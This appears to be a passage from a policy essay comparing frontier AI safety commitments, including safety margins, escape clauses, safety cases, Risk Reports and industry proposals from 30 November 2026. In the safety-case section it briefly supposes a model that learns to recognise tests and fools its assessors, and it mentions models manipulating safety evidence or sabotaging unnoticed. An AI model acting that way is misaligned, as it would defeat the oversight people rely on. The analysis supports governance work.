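Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute. Its 2024 revision required a full assessment after each fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements made after training. If a developer used both numbers, the effective compute of a model just short of the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for error. If the testers had missed ability worth a doubling of effective compute, the combined increase would be 4 × 2 = 8, which exceeds the sixfold margin, and the model could become dangerous between tests.

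A margin measured in compute also gives less warning when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a sixfold margin lasts about 9.8 months. At twice that rate of progress, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic in November, the same margin would last about 4.9 months.

Margins correct a misplaced line only if it is slightly too late. They make an early line even earlier, and they don't help with a danger that nobody is testing for. They give some protection against self-serving decisions, because the company has to respond before the model is at its most valuable. But a company that crosses an early trigger can also tell itself that the real danger is still some way off.

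### Escape clauses

An escape clause is meant for a line that does little good because rivals ignore it. The clauses written so far differ mainly in how bad things must be before a company can use them.

METR's 2023 clause applied only if other developers posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's "extreme emergency" footnote from the same year was narrower, and the example that Williams and Freund quote from it specified that AI would help in the defence. Under the clause that replaced the footnote in 2024, it was enough for a rival to be at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

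The broader clause is much easier to satisfy. If five rivals are close to a threshold and each has an independent 80% chance of having equivalent safeguards, the chance that all five do is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

The company could therefore use the clause about two-thirds of the time, even though most of its rivals would usually be behaving well.

METR also wanted the company to declare that its own scaling was unsafe. Public alarm was supposed to be the penalty for using the clause, but Karnofsky expects that nobody would respond to the declaration. As in Lohmann's model, a way out of a commitment works only if taking it carries a penalty, so the clause would not work if everyone ignored the declaration.

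His prediction is plausible but largely untested. When Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI also has a clause and did not invoke it when it announced Astra. A clause would be harder to abuse if an outsider had to confirm the facts about rivals, and if it expired after a few months unless somebody confirmed them again. It still wouldn't help with a line that misses a danger altogether.

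### Fixing the procedure instead of the answer

A developer can also promise to follow a set process for making decisions, without promising a particular outcome. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, internal experts draft a risk assessment and separate reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision and send it, with the reviewers' comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ordinary staff can read the unredacted report. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

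These promises require little foresight, because a reviewer can object to a danger that no threshold addresses, and an employee can complain about it. But a company can follow every step and still approve a dangerous model. Anthropic commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Adding signatures may not help much either. If a chief executive approved 30% of dangerous models, a second approver with the same error rate, working independently, would reduce that to 9%. But if the second approver read the same report, had the same interests and repeated nine in ten of the chief executive's mistakes, the figure would fall only to 27%.

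Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. This would take little effort, and it would make more people answerable for the decision. How much safety it added would depend on how willing the board was to disagree with management.

### Making the developer argue its case

In a safety case, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, but may choose how. Anthropic now takes this approach in its recommendations for the industry. It found that listing the controls for future models was "overly rigid", so it asks developers for a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause particular kinds of harm.

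Its sabotage threshold shows how a developer's safety argument can change while the rule stays the same. At first, the developer might only have to show that its models can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Once they can, the developer would need other evidence, which might include restrictions on what the models can reach, monitoring of what they do, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive or manipulate people.

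This avoids requiring the wrong safeguard years in advance, but someone still has to decide when an argument is due and whether it is good enough. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks third parties should eventually make both decisions for the whole industry.

An argument can also look stronger than it is because its parts depend on each other. Suppose a developer has four safeguards, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the model has learned to recognise tests and has fooled the people assessing all four, the total risk is about

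0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1%,

or a hundred times higher. Anthropic has a similar worry about its threshold for automated research. By that point AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety argument, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic's Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap are its main replacements for the promises it dropped in February 2026. In a Risk Report, the company has to assess the risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The report must cover all publicly released models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. Anthropic also promises to say so if it thinks its models are dangerous in absolute terms, even when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

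Risk Reports also contain a modest commitment that needs almost no foresight. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must keep to that description or report any noteworthy change, and it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. A promise about what the company already does is much easier to get right than one about what it will do in three years, but such a promise can't require the company to build anything new.

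Anthropic's Roadmap is meant to survive a misplaced line. It lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. They are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade itself on them publicly, keep old versions online and discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports. It will also "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because the company can't meet it. Anthropic can therefore change a badly chosen goal fairly easily, but it can do the same with a well-chosen goal that turns out to be inconvenient.

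Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only in limited cases, mainly after a model has crossed the automated research threshold. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They get a nearly unredacted copy of the report. Anthropic, which calls the process an experiment, asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

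METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reporting in May and November suggest that outside reviews are worth having. But under the policy a reviewer can only comment, so a critical review doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic found in November that it had met the research threshold, which should at least make these reviews compulsory more often.

The Roadmap is harder to judge from the work Anthropic has announced. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems this autumn. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. That is a large effort on subjects the Roadmap covers. But the number of issues fixed is little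 evidence of whether Anthropic met a particular goal on time, and it would have to do that to show that a target without a penalty can work.

### Would it help if rivals shared the line?

None of these designs removes developers' fear of falling behind. One answer is to have every leading developer accept the same restriction. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal from GovAI, would have all frontier developers pause certain research and development when evaluations found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A shared pause would make it easier for each company to comply, but it would also make the placement of the line more important, because a mistake would affect the whole industry.

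Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). The first is checking by outside evaluators embedded in each company. The second is common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei expected some forms of the second to be legally difficult without government support.

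The embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wants them to be free to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"* (2026).

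Evaluators can be useful even when a threshold is in the wrong place. An evaluator with this access might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was off during the July tests, although no capability line required it to be on. But evaluators can't force a company to act unless someone gives them that power. Companies also find full access hard to accept. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment by Anthropic, and later OpenAI, but says neither has fully delivered the promised access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

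### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed principles for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered five as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". OpenAI proposed two for shared standards. The table gives the trigger for each, using accounts of Amodei's plan from Mynavi News, Hot Air (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026) and La Nación (*Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, 2026).

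| Principle | Trigger | What happens | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei 1: risk assessment | A developer starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it | The developer assesses the risks; it must also disclose serious incidents | What makes an assessment good enough |
| Amodei 2: testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers find an unacceptable risk | The authorities may block release, training or internal use, following a set procedure | How much risk is unacceptable |
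| Amodei 3: embedded evaluators | A company develops models at or near the frontier | Evaluators get access similar to an employee's | How much access that means in practice |
| Amodei 4: waiting period | A developer finishes a model with much greater capabilities | It may not use the model to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days; an agency can extend this | How large an advance counts |
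| Amodei 5: pacing | A model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards | The authorities may block training or deployment | The exact thresholds and safeguards |
| OpenAI 1: evolving limits | AI reaches a limit on how far it may surpass people | Developers stay within the limit until it moves | The limit, and who moves it |
| OpenAI 2: proof of safeguards | A developer wants to go past a capability threshold | It must first demonstrate sufficient safeguards | The thresholds and the standard of proof |

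Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's second are close to the original if-then commitments. The main difference is that Amodei gives the authorities the power to stop a developer. OpenAI has at least suggested perplexity as the main measure and, as a first test, whether people can still monitor the models. It accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

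OpenAI's first principle is more unusual because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. The company reasons that a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. It wants the limits to change as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. This would make a badly placed limit easier to correct, but a company that wanted to go faster could always argue that its techniques had improved. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't explain how society would decide.

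Amodei's waiting period is the most precise of the seven. It begins when a new model is a substantial advance, so nobody has to predict which ability will be dangerous, and it lasts a set number of days. It is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps to build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, and exempts safety and security research.

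A 14-day waiting period may achieve very little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

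Amodei had hoped in September for "even an extra year or two". On a straight line through Gould and Bostock's two results, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay:

(126 − 37) / (60 − 14) ≈ 1.9.

A 90-day wait would then delay superintelligence by about six months, and a six-month wait would delay it by about a year. These figures are only a rough extension of one uncertain forecasting model. They also measure the value of waiting only by how long it postpones superintelligence, although two weeks of careful study might reveal a serious fault in an AI model.

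The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

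The gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 roughly shows how much a shared rule is supposed to change. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could lose two-thirds of it by waiting 60 days alone. If everyone waited, the order would stay roughly the same, except that an American law would not bind developers in China.

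Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted this, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. No line triggered the delay, and Anthropic will judge for itself when to end it. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he believes AI can be built safely, but he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise has the strongest consequence of any commitment in his essay, but it has no trigger that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice if AI couldn't be built safely.

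Other critics want a line that nobody can adjust. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar says the country must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban would be hard for companies to weaken, but someone would still have to decide which systems humans can't control, preferably before any are built.

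Giving the decision to a regulator also leaves a problem of self-interest, because regulators have interests of their own. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei thinks a great deal about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Regulators can be wrong, slow or too close to the companies they oversee. But they don't lose a product when they say no, so they don't have the particular bias that Karnofsky described.

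### What the law enforces now

California's SB 53 goes furthest in making a company's own framework binding. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large frontier developer fails to publish its framework or to follow it. The developer can still change its own thresholds, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

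European Union law requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but the code of practice, under which they write and implement a framework, is voluntary. Developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. None of the three laws sets a capability level at which a developer must stop.

Mowshowitz sees Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 as a sign that any company could game the risk assessments Amodei wants. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the voluntary policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but no outsider can veto it.

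Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the safety rules. Liability would cover some dangers that nobody drew a line for, but only after someone had been harmed.

The table compares the designs on the two problems, assuming that a company keeps to the terms of each.

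| Design | Protection against a misplaced line | Protection against self-serving revision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Some if the line is slightly late; makes an early line worse | Some, because the decision comes before the model is most valuable |
| Escape clause | Only where rivals make obedience pointless | Weak, unless using it is costly or an outsider must agree |
| Procedural commitment | Good, if reviewers look beyond the listed dangers | Weak, because the company can follow the procedure and approve anything |
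| Safety case | Good against the wrong safeguard, weaker against the wrong trigger | Depends on who judges the argument |
| Risk Reports | Good for present risks | Some, because readers can see changes that the company discloses |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Good, because goals are easy to correct | Weak, because the company sets and grades its own goals |
| Embedded evaluators | Good at finding dangers that no line covers | Strong on disclosure if they can publish freely; no power to stop work |
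| Waiting period | Good on which ability matters; the length may be wrong | Strong in law, weak as a company's experiment |
| Shared thresholds with a regulator | Depends on how easily the regulator can move them | Strong, if companies don't control the regulator |
| Legal duty to follow one's own framework | None | Some, because the developer must justify changes publicly |
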